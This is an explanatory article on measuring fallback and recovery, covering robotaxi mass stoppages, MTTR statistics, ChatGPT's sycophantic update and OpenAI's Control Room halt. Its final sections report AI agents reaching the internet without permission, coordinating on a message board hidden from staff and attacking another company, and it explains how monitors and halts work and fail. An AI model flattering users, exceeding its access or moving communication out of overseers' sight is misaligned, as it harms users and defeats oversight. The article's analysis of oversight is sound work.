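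If a person is under the car, moving will almost certainly injure her further, so the car should stay stopped in nearly any lane. The formula gives the right answer for both San Francisco and Wuhan only if the car's estimate of *m* is roughly right. The Cruise car had no information that would have led it to a high estimate, so a cautious developer could set *m* high after any collision until a person has checked the scene.

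For a whole fleet, the figure to report is:

fallback risk per million miles = fallbacks per million miles × average of (*m* + *h* × *t*)

This comparison of two imaginary fleets uses the same values of *h* and a 30-minute wait. Fleet A's vehicles always stop where they are, which counts as completing the fallback. Fleet B's vehicles try to reach a quiet kerb but sometimes fail, and each attempt carries a 0.1% chance of a collision.

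| Per million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | 20 | 20 |
| Completed | 20 (100%) | 18 (90%) |
| Cars that end up in a fast lane | 10 | 2 |
| Cars that end up somewhere quiet | 10 | 18 |
| Expected collisions while moving | 0 | 0.02 |
| Expected collisions while stopped | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| **Expected collisions in total** | **0.30** | **0.09** |

Fleet A has the better completion rate but more than three times the risk. A useful measure must therefore record how often cars use the fallback, how often they complete it, and how dangerous each car's final position is. A stopped car can be harmless on a side street at noon but very dangerous on an elevated road at night, so the record of each position has to include the road type, traffic speed and time of day.

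A fleet may have fewer fallbacks because it has fewer faults or because it drives on when it should stop, so the developer needs to look for fallbacks that should have happened and didn't. Collisions with stopped cars are too rare for one company to measure *h* well on every kind of road. It could start with national crash data on broken-down vehicles, which would at least distinguish the risk of stopping in a fast lane from the risk of stopping at the kerb. The table also counts all collisions equally, and a real version should weight them by severity.

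The waiting time *t* is the easiest part to regulate. Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required operators to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that warns readers to check the official texts. If staff arrived in 15 minutes instead of 30, the risk from waiting would halve. But if the deadline applies to departure rather than arrival, an operator could comply even when its staff are then delayed by a traffic jam that its own cars caused.

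An average fallback rate also doesn't show when many cars stop at once for the same reason. Apollo Go's cars had driven more than 220 million kilometres without anyone on board to take over, so 100 stops in one night add only one fallback per 2.2 million kilometres. But on the illustrative figures above, 100 cars left in fast lanes for half an hour would lead to about three collisions. The real risk may have been lower, because not every car was in a fast lane and a traffic jam slows the vehicles approaching from behind. Alongside the average, a developer should therefore report the largest number of cars that have stopped in one area at the same time.

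### Robots that can't safely stop

Many other robots can't even default to standing still. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it may fall on somebody if its motors lose power or freeze mid-step. A robot arm that lets go when it stops will drop whatever it is carrying. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests that such robots may instead need to switch to a lower-risk state that depends on the task. It treats self-driving cars as a useful reference for robotics but not a direct template, partly for this reason.

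Suppose a two-legged robot is carrying a pan of hot oil in a restaurant kitchen when one of its cameras fails. A reasonable fallback would be to stop walking while keeping its balance, warn the people nearby, put the pan on the nearest clear surface, crouch and only then switch off its motors. That may take ten seconds, and the robot still needs power, balance sensors, working joints and some information about where people are throughout. If no clear surface is within reach, it may be safer for the robot to hold the pan still and wait for somebody to take it.

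The measure for such a robot should also list what has to keep working until the fallback is complete. A backup camera is little help if the power supply it shares with the main camera fails. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that duplicated parts can share software, communications, calibration or power. Engineers can test for this by cutting each shared supply at every stage of the fallback and recording where the robot, the pan and the people end up.

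## The San Francisco blackout: recovery when a whole fleet needs help

The risk from a stopped robotaxi grows with every minute it waits for help, and the wait can be much longer when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark intersections, but they sent so many requests for remote assistance that the company's staff fell behind. Some of the cars waiting for an answer blocked traffic.

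### From the first dark lights to the suspension

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a confirmation request, asking a remote assistant to check that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer.

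The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. Together, the two filings give this timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
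| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; 911 dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | Staff call the hotline about a Waymo blocking an ambulance |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service; staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports to the city about stuck robotaxis peak |
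| Next day | Waymo resumes service in most areas |

Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the requests surged, but almost six hours after the first lights went dark. An ambulance crew would care about the time until the streets were clear, which neither interval measures. Reports to the city peaked after the suspension, partly because the cars still had to get off the road. Some reports may also have come in long after a car first got stuck.

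A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. The company's staff testified that they hadn't cancelled trips at once because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

### What each number counts

Waymo and the city have published several figures about that day, and they measure very different things.

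| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark traffic lights that Waymo's cars crossed | How long the cars waited first |
| 829 | Cars in the affected area at any time from noon to 11 p.m. | How many of them got stuck |
| 1,593 | Stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car could not proceed without outside help | Shorter stops, and how long the others lasted |
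| Over 96% | Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | How long that took |
| 62 | Cars that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved | How long the cars waited, and whether they were in the way |
| 53 minutes | One 911 dispatcher's call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold | How long any car was stuck |

The 829 cars made 1,593 stops, or 1.9 each on average. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently by counting each stop as a separate car. Waymo has not published the largest number of cars stuck at once.

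Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings also doesn't give a failure rate for dark intersections. Many of the stops happened elsewhere, and a car that waited 20 minutes for an answer and then crossed could appear in both totals.

The 120-second threshold comes from the commission's definition of a "stoppage event". Counting these events leaves out a stop of 119 seconds and gives a two-hour stop the same weight as a three-minute one. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, argues that much shorter stalls can cause long tailbacks when the traffic lights are out. This is plausible, because ten cars that each hesitate for 100 seconds, one after another, would hold up a lane for nearly 17 minutes without producing a stoppage event.

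Waymo objects that the total overstates its effect on traffic. The total may include cars that were waiting behind another stationary vehicle or at a congested merge, and it sometimes takes an expert's review to tell whether a car needed the help it received. The objection is fair, since human drivers also sat still for more than two minutes that evening, but outsiders can't correct for it without more detailed data.

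The distribution of durations isn't public. In January, Waymo refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It later chose to disclose the totals but not the durations or locations, and at the March hearing it again declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

The published figures imply a minimum total of 53 hours, which is what the 1,593 stops would add up to if each had lasted exactly two minutes. With an average of ten minutes, the total would be 266 hours. City records give a few individual delays, including 40 minutes for the ambulance and 41 minutes for a public transport vehicle, but these may be among the longest.

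Averages would hide the worst cases anyway. Dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, an average of only about five minutes per call. If the 53-minute call was one of the 31, the other 30 averaged less than three and a half minutes.

The city's records have gaps too. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and said busy staff had left many others unrecorded. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved a car, while the city counted at least four. The city also warned that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Dispatchers received 43% more 911 calls than on an average day, and most of the calls were unrelated to robotaxis.

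### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent or how quickly its staff could answer them, but a simple queue model with invented figures shows how such a delay develops. Suppose remote assistants can clear 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 10 requests arrive every minute at even intervals, so no queue forms. Then a blackout raises the rate to 30 a minute for an hour.

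1. Every minute, 30 requests arrive and the assistants clear 20, so the backlog grows by 10. After an hour, it is 600.
2. The last request to arrive in that hour has 600 others ahead of it. At 20 a minute, it waits 30 minutes.
3. Demand falls back to 10 a minute. The assistants now clear 10 more requests than arrive, so the backlog takes another hour to disappear.

The same reasoning works for any surge:

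backlog = (surge rate − clearing rate) × length of surge

longest wait = backlog ÷ clearing rate

time to clear = backlog ÷ (clearing rate − normal rate)

A graph of this backlog is a triangle, like the one Bruneau's group used for lost service after an earthquake. The triangle is 600 requests high and 120 minutes wide, so the total wait is ½ × 600 × 120 = 36,000 minutes. The 2,400 requests that arrive in those two hours wait an average of 15 minutes each.

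The assistants eventually answer every request, so 100% of the cars could drive on by themselves, but 2,240 of the 2,400 requests wait longer than two minutes. Waymo's figure of over 96% could therefore go with either short or very long delays.

Averaging the episode with ordinary days would hide it almost completely. At 10 requests a minute, the assistants receive 432,000 requests in a 30-day month. Adding the surge raises the month's average wait from zero to five seconds.

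The next table shows how the outcome changes if one part of the example is different.

| Change | Largest backlog | Longest wait | Time to clear after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| The surge lasts two hours | 1,200 | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Assistants clear 25 requests a minute | 300 | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| The company ends the surge after 15 minutes | 150 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
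| Cars send half as many requests in the surge | 0 | None | None |

Increasing the assistants' capacity by a quarter cuts the longest wait by more than half. Acting early helps more, and making the requests unnecessary removes the queue.

The delay in a real queue could be shorter or longer than in this one. A waiting car probably sends no new requests, which limits the backlog to the number of cars in the area. But a stuck car can trap the cars behind it, which may then need help too. The president of the city's firefighters' union described this chain reaction to KQED in July. Soon after the blackout, Smith noted that some robotaxis had blocked others and suggested that poor management of the queue could add to the delay caused by too few staff.

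The order in which requests are answered matters in that case. If one car is blocking nine others that are otherwise able to move, answering it first frees all ten, while answering the last car in line first frees none. A system that treats every request separately has no way to prioritize the blocking car. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since told the supervisors that it has a system for putting urgent problems first.

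### Shared causes

A blackout is a shared cause, a single event that makes many units fail or need help at once. Staffing plans based on ordinary days can fall far short during such events. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment, and that their problems are independent. On average, eight cars need help at a time, and the chance that more than 20 do is below 1 in 10,000. Twenty assistants, each helping one car, would therefore almost always be enough. But if a blackout affects a quarter of the fleet, 200 cars need help at once.

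KQED reported in March that Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. That could be more than enough on a normal day, when most cars need no help, and far too few in a blackout. Myrna Melgar, the supervisor who chaired the hearing, called the company's support "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

An event that strands many cars at once can also hinder the people and facilities needed to recover them. The San Francisco blackout cut power at Waymo's facilities while its cars were getting stuck. It also worsened the traffic that retrieval crews had to cross and made more work for the firefighters and dispatchers who had to deal with the cars. Delays in one part of the response lengthen delays in the others.

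From data collected on ordinary days, a company can measure how long an assistant takes to deal with one request and estimate how many requests its whole team could clear. It can't learn from that data how many requests a blackout, an earthquake or a failed phone network would produce, so a recovery time measured on ordinary days is a poor guide to the next mass stoppage.

### A failure of management or of design?

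Philip Koopman, the self-driving safety specialist who analysed the Cruise crash, called the blackout an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune. He saw no sign of a software failure. He thought the company couldn't support so many cars at once and should have suspended its service as soon as they began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

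The timeline supports him on the suspension. By then, dispatchers had been calling the hotline for almost three hours, and the requests had exceeded normal levels for almost an hour. Dispatchers had had similar trouble during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message, according to SFMTA. In December, Mayor Daniel Lurie again had to contact the company directly. He said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

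Suspending service early removes transport that people need during a blackout. A company that stopped every time a few traffic lights failed would strand passengers unnecessarily, and Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages. Waymo needed a trigger for suspending service, such as requests arriving faster than its staff could handle them.

The software's design also contributed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. The software may have worked as intended in each car but been unsuitable for a fleet of that size.

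Waymo's fixes address both problems. It has added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but at the hearing it could not say how many people it had added.

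Sending fewer requests should shorten the queue more reliably than hiring a few more assistants. But it also removes a human check at intersections where drivers may be confused, so the developer has to count bad crossings as well as long waits. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance repeats social media reports that some Waymos drove through dark intersections without stopping. These reports are weak evidence, but they describe the kind of error that would matter more if cars waited less.

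### The phone must be answered in 30 seconds

From 1 July 2026, AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, requires operators of driverless cars to have a hotline on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds, according to KQED. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted that limit with the call of more than 50 minutes in December.

The rule sets a clear limit on how long an operator can take to answer the phone and would have saved dispatchers a lot of time, but it doesn't limit how long the car takes to move. Staff first called about the blocked ambulance at 5:28 p.m., and at 5:55 they were still asking when a field team would arrive. An operator could answer every call in ten seconds without shortening that delay. The fire department's deputy chief told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a car even after firefighters get through to them.

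The law also covers electronic requests to keep driverless cars away from an emergency. When a fire broke out near Grant Avenue during the blackout, the city sent these requests at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but by 5:43 a Waymo was blocking the street and holding up a fire crew. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold. A useful measure would therefore start with the city's first message or call and end when the road is clear.

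### Did the later stoppages go better?

The clearest test came on 4 July 2026, three days after the hotline rule took effect. More than 100,000 people visited San Francisco for the holiday fireworks, and dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people lost phone service. Koopman told the station that a car can't get help without communications, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once even when communications work.

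Chang (2026) reports in *Executive Director's Report*, a memo to the county transportation authority's board, that Waymo had coordinated with the city beforehand, but some cars stood for so long that their batteries ran out and tow trucks had to remove them. The mayor cited reports that the manual overrides, meant to let public safety staff move a car, had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)). Waymo blamed extreme congestion, which it said had affected "several" of its vehicles. It also pointed to other large events that its cars had handled well, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl.

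These accounts don't include the number of stoppages, how long they lasted or how long callers were on hold, so nobody can compare July with December on the same measure. July also had a different cause. The fix for dark traffic lights did little against crowds, jammed roads and a failing phone network, but it may still work well in the next blackout. In both events, though, dozens of cars needed help at the same time and did not get it soon enough.

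In November, the company acted sooner. It tracked an approaching storm, reduced its fleet and paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several cars causing traffic jams. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that before the next storm, on 23 November, Waymo stopped its San Francisco service at 4 a.m. with no date for its return.

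This is an improvement in deciding when to stop, but it doesn't show that Waymo can now clear a backlog faster, because the pause was meant to prevent one. Storms can also be forecast, unlike substation fires or earthquakes. After the July gridlock, Smith told ABC7 that keeping driverless cars away from big events could be a short-term answer in some situations, but that hospital staff and cleaners on night shifts still have to travel.

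### Emergency drills

Waymo told the commission in its January filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address. The events of July make that claim harder to accept. San Francisco wants the state to require every operator to write an emergency plan suited to its fleet's size, consult local agencies about it, and update it as the fleet grows. Operators would also have to test the plan with public agencies in tabletop exercises, where managers talk through an imagined disaster, and, if asked, in drills on real roads.

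After 4 July, the mayor asked the state to make companies demonstrate four abilities before they operate during major events: keeping cars from getting stranded in traffic lanes, adjusting operations in real time, sharing information with local agencies, and showing their readiness through testing rather than live service. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

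Each kind of exercise can test a different part of the response. A tabletop exercise can show who has the authority to suspend service and what would make them do it. It can't measure how fast assistants answer, but a company could do that by sending them simulated requests at the rate recorded on 20 December, then at three times that rate. A drill on closed roads could test whether firefighters can move a car when the phone network is down. In both the simulation and the drill, the company should record the longest wait, the largest number of cars stopped in traffic lanes at once, and the time until the last lane is clear.

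An announced drill would still give a flattering result if the company brought in extra assistants for the day. The blackout happened on the Saturday before Christmas, so a fairer test would start without warning and use only the staff on duty.

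## Online services and AI models: timing a recovery

Robotaxi operators have had few mass stoppages and have published little about how long each car waited. Companies that run online services, such as payment systems and web shops, have far more data on recovery. They usually summarise it as mean time to recovery (MTTR), but even hundreds of incidents may be too few for that average to show whether recovery has become faster.

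AI developers have also begun to publish recovery times. In 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to withdraw a faulty ChatGPT update, and the company now says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Both figures exclude the time needed to detect the problem.

### What the R stands for

The R in MTTR ("mean time to R") can stand for respond, repair, recover or resolve, and companies don't always define these words the same way.

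Suppose an online shop stops taking payments at 2:00 p.m. because of a fault. An alarm goes off at 2:10, and an engineer starts work at 2:15. By 2:40, the engineer has switched payments to a backup server, so customers can buy things again. The original server is working by 5:15. At 2:00 p.m. the next day, the team finishes a change that prevents the fault from recurring.

| Meaning of R | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
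|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | Alarm goes off | Engineer starts work | 5 minutes |
| Recover | Payments fail | Customers can pay again | 40 minutes |
| Repair | Engineer starts work | Original server works | 3 hours |
| Resolve | Payments fail | The fault can't recur | 24 hours |

MTTR began in manufacturing as the average time needed to repair a broken physical part, according to Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair Is Not Always A Useful Security Metric*. If a factory has one machine and no spare, production resumes when the repair is finished, but an online service with a backup can recover hours before anyone repairs the fault.

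GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, part of the software company's public handbook, ends the measurement at a fifth point, mitigation, when engineers have brought the effect on users under control. GitLab aims for an average of under 30 minutes. It also aims to detect more than 80% of its most severe incidents internally. The second target complements the first because a company that learns of its outages from customers could still have a short time from detection to mitigation.

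*Incident response metrics*, a guide from the incident-management software vendor Rootly, advises choosing one definition of recovery time and recording its start and end times for every incident. It also recommends publishing the median and 90th percentile alongside the mean, because one long outage can double the mean.

### A lower average without a faster recovery

The mean recovery time can mislead even when recovery is defined consistently. Suppose a service has ten incidents in a month, nine lasting 10 minutes and one lasting 500. The mean is 59 minutes, although no incident lasted close to that long.

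The next table shows how two possible changes would affect the mean. In the first, staff also log ten 5-minute incidents that they would previously have ignored. In the second, engineers prevent eight of the original 10-minute incidents.

| | Incidents | Total minutes | Mean | Median | Over within 30 minutes | Longer than 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original month | 10 | 590 | 59 | 10 | 90% | 1 |
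| Ten 5-minute incidents added | 20 | 640 | 32 | 7.5 | 95% | 1 |
| Eight 10-minute incidents prevented | 2 | 510 | 255 | 255 | 50% | 1 |

Logging the small incidents cuts the mean recovery time almost in half, although nothing recovers faster. Preventing the eight short incidents improves the service but more than quadruples the mean. A manager paid to reduce MTTR would therefore have a reason to log trivial incidents and no reason to prevent short ones.

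Neither the median nor the share of incidents that end within 30 minutes solves this problem. GitLab aims to mitigate more than 80% of its most severe incidents within 30 minutes. If all the incidents in the table were that severe, the service would meet this target in the original month and miss it after the improvement. GitLab also tracks the number of incidents that take more than 60 minutes to mitigate and aims to bring it towards zero. That number is one in every row of the table, which correctly shows that neither change has dealt with the 500-minute outage.

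### Can the mean detect a real improvement?

In 2021, Štěpán Davidovič of Google tested whether MTTR can show that a new tool or procedure has made recovery faster. As Davidovič explains in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, he used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen data. The method works like this:

1. Draw two random groups of incidents from a company's real records, to represent the periods before and after a change.
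2. Shorten every incident in the second group by 10%.
3. Calculate the mean of each group and check whether the second is lower.
4. Repeat with new random groups and count how often the mean reveals the improvement.

Leaving out step 2 shows how often the mean appears to improve when nothing has changed.

The records came from three companies and covered 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, including 173, 103 and 609 from 2019, according to slides from a USENIX conference talk. The mean did not reliably reveal the 10% improvement and sometimes showed an improvement when there was none, as Benninghoff also explains in *Measuring Incident Duration* (2025). Davidovič concluded that MTTR and similar averages are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

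A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a company has 50 incidents before a change and 50 after it, about a year's worth for the smallest of the three. Suppose also that the standard deviation of the durations is twice their mean, which is slightly less spread out than the ten incidents in the original month above. If the change shortens every incident by 10%, the random variation in the difference between the two averages, as a share of the mean, is:

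2 × √((1 + 0.9²) ÷ 50) ≈ 0.38

The company is looking for a 10% improvement when chance alone typically moves the result by 38%. The mean would stay the same or rise about 40% of the time, even though every incident was shorter. If nothing had changed, the mean would still fall by at least 10% about 40% of the time.

Reducing both errors to 5% would take about 2,000 incidents in each period. At 103 incidents a year, the company would need 19 years of data from before the change and 19 from after it. These figures treat incidents as independent and use a normal approximation, which is rough for such uneven data, but a more precise method wouldn't make 50 incidents enough.

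### What the public incident reports add

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects reports that companies have published about their own failures. Its 2021 edition held 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, going back to 2008, according to ITOps Times. Verica, the company behind the database, says VOID researchers had examined nearly 10,000 incidents by the second annual report. They ran experiments similar to Davidovič's and also concluded that MTTR doesn't describe the reliability of complex software.

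According to InfoQ, more than half of the incidents appeared to outsiders to be over within two hours, and the durations were strongly skewed. A few very long incidents can therefore determine the mean, as in the example. Two hours is a poor target for other companies, because companies choose which failures to write about in public, and engineers may keep working long after customers stop noticing a problem.

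Duration is also a poor measure of how hard an incident was to deal with. According to the USENIX slides, two incidents of the same length can involve very different amounts of surprise and uncertainty. For example, a familiar fault with a slow but simple fix can last as long as one that confuses four teams until somebody makes a lucky guess.

InfoQ's summary recommends two replacements for MTTR. One is the cost of coordination, such as how many people and teams an incident required. The other is a service-level objective, a target for the service that users receive, such as 99.9% availability.

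If the incidents in the example were complete outages in a 30-day month, the service was available 98.63% of the time. Preventing eight incidents improves availability to 98.82%. Both results miss a 99.9% target, which allows 43 minutes of downtime, and most of the excess comes from the one long outage. If a company calculates availability from customers' failed requests instead, logging more small incidents doesn't affect it.

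Some engineers think the critics of MTTR go too far. Benninghoff, who has worked with data on cybersecurity incidents, believes it would be a mistake to stop measuring duration, and uses simulations to work out how many incidents a company needs to detect a change. De Vesine and Luck, engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, warn that MTTR produces "spurious insights and perverse incentives" when incidents are rare. But they also say that engineers can't just tell managers to stop measuring, and that they have to offer managers something better.

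The mean is still useful for budgeting, because multiplying it by the number of incidents gives the total downtime. It can also work well for a step that takes about the same time each time, such as an automatic switch to a backup server. If the standard deviation were a fifth of the mean instead of twice the mean, 20 incidents in each period would be enough to detect a 10% improvement with the same reliability.

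### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

An outage is usually easy to notice because something stops working. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025, the model still answered questions normally but had become sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Most of the following timeline comes from that account.

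| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers say the model feels slightly off, but OpenAI decides to launch it |
| Thursday 24 April | Release begins |
| Friday 25 April | Release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, staff are sure that the behaviour is wrong |
| Late on Sunday | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the problem |
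| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The previous version is back for free users, with paying users due to follow later that day |

The last entry comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Recovery took about 24 hours measured from the start of the rollback, two days from when staff were sure of the problem, and five days from the release. It took longer still if the testers' doubts count as the first detection. In that case, OpenAI noticed the fault before any customer could have reported it, and most of the delay came from deciding what to do.

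The doubts were hard to act on because the tests looked good. OpenAI had run offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, and those that examined behaviour gave generally good results. It had also run A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version while others keep the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

However, no test that could affect the launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The company also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. IronFleet's specification lacked the exactly-once rule altogether, whereas OpenAI had written its rule down but had no launch test for it. Comparing the list of tests with the Model Spec line by line could have revealed this gap, which the test scores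 alone would not have shown.

The A/B tests were also badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to cause it. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of ratings. If training teaches a model to flatter users, the flattery may raise its score on a test that measures approval.

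That also limits how much a gradual release protects users. Engineers often give an update to 1% of users first, so that a fault affects few people. OpenAI did test the update on a small group, but such a test only helps if somebody measures the right thing or listens to the people who object.

OpenAI responded quickly once it was sure of the problem. The change to the system prompt took effect within hours and, by OpenAI's account, removed much of the harm before the slower rollback began. The company says the rollback took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. That seems reasonable for a service that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used every week.

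Restoring the old model did not repair everything. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes harmful responses from the update, and anyone who had acted on one would still have faced the consequences. OpenAI also still had to change its launch process, and said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when the scores look good. In MTTR terms, the service had recovered by 29 April, but OpenAI had not yet resolved the cause.

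The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer account to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after an outage. The account covers the decision that went wrong as well as the technical cause, which a recovery time alone can't show.

### What OpenAI can stop in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives a much shorter recovery time. It describes how the company protects its most advanced models from training to public release. These protections include a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also reports.

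The company calls the system Control Room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains how it stops a job:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it can alert staff or pause the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
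4. The software refuses the request, so the model can't continue.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store that the permission check uses. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

The figure has some advantages over an MTTR. It is a maximum, so many easy cases can't improve it, and a single job that runs for 40 seconds after an order would disprove it. The halt also doesn't require the model to cooperate. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. That would interrupt a lot of research at once, but a paused training job doesn't endanger anyone nearby, unlike a robotaxi that stops in a fast lane.

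OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers work on the company's research infrastructure, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for its public services. The 35-second figure is therefore not an estimate of how fast the company could withdraw another faulty version of ChatGPT. Blocking a model's output also stops only new actions by that model. The halt may not affect a file that an agent has already sent or a program it has already started on another computer.

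### Four stages of a recovery

OpenAI starts the 35-second clock at "a decision to intervene". By then, somebody or something has already noticed the problem and chosen to act. The full recovery has four stages:

total time = detection + decision + halt + repair

Detection runs from the first harmful action until it triggers an alarm or a person notices it. The decision stage ends with an order to stop, and the halt ends when the model can no longer act. Repair covers everything after that, including undoing the harm, fixing the cause and telling those affected.

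Suppose a model misbehaves for six hours before anybody notices, and staff then immediately order a halt, which takes 35 seconds. The halt accounts for about 0.2% of the 21,635 seconds the model was active. Making the halt instantaneous would save 35 seconds, while detecting the problem in half the time would save three hours.

Stopping a system can take much longer than detecting the problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet without permission. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

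The table compares that incident with two hypothetical incidents in which staff order a halt as soon as they acknowledge the alert, and the halt takes the full 35 seconds.

| | 20 September | Same alert, 35-second halt | Six hours undetected, 35-second halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action to alert | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 hours |
| Alert to acknowledgement | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
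| Acknowledgement to halt | 2 hours 27 minutes | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
| **Time until the model stops** | **2 hours 42 minutes** | **15 minutes 35 seconds** | **6 hours 3 minutes 35 seconds** |
| Share after acknowledgement | 91% | 4% | 0.2% |

A working 35-second halt could have ended the September incident about 90% sooner if staff had decided immediately. Stan's timings don't show how much of the two hours and 27 minutes staff spent realising that the automatic stop had failed, choosing what to do and carrying it out, so a faster halt alone could have saved less time.

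The incident also shows that a halt should be measured by both its speed and how often it works. If an automatic stop takes 35 seconds in 99 cases out of 100 and fails for two and a half hours in the other, the average time to stop is about two minutes. That one failure accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total time, but anyone looking only at the usual speed would miss it. OpenAI could report the share of halt orders that take effect within 35 seconds and how long the exceptions lasted.

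A stage's share of the time can also differ from its share of the harm. Suppose an agent reads files harmlessly for six hours and then starts deleting 50 a second. A monitor detects the deletions after ten seconds and automatically orders a halt, which takes another 35 seconds to complete. The agent deletes 500 files before the order and 1,750 after it, so the halt stage accounts for 78% of the damage. OpenAI is right to want those 35 seconds closer to zero when detection is fast and harm accumulates quickly.

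When detection takes months, the speed of the halt hardly matters, since 35 seconds is less than a thousandth of 1% of even two months. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been working together for months, using a message board that staff didn't know about, before some of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The slow stages

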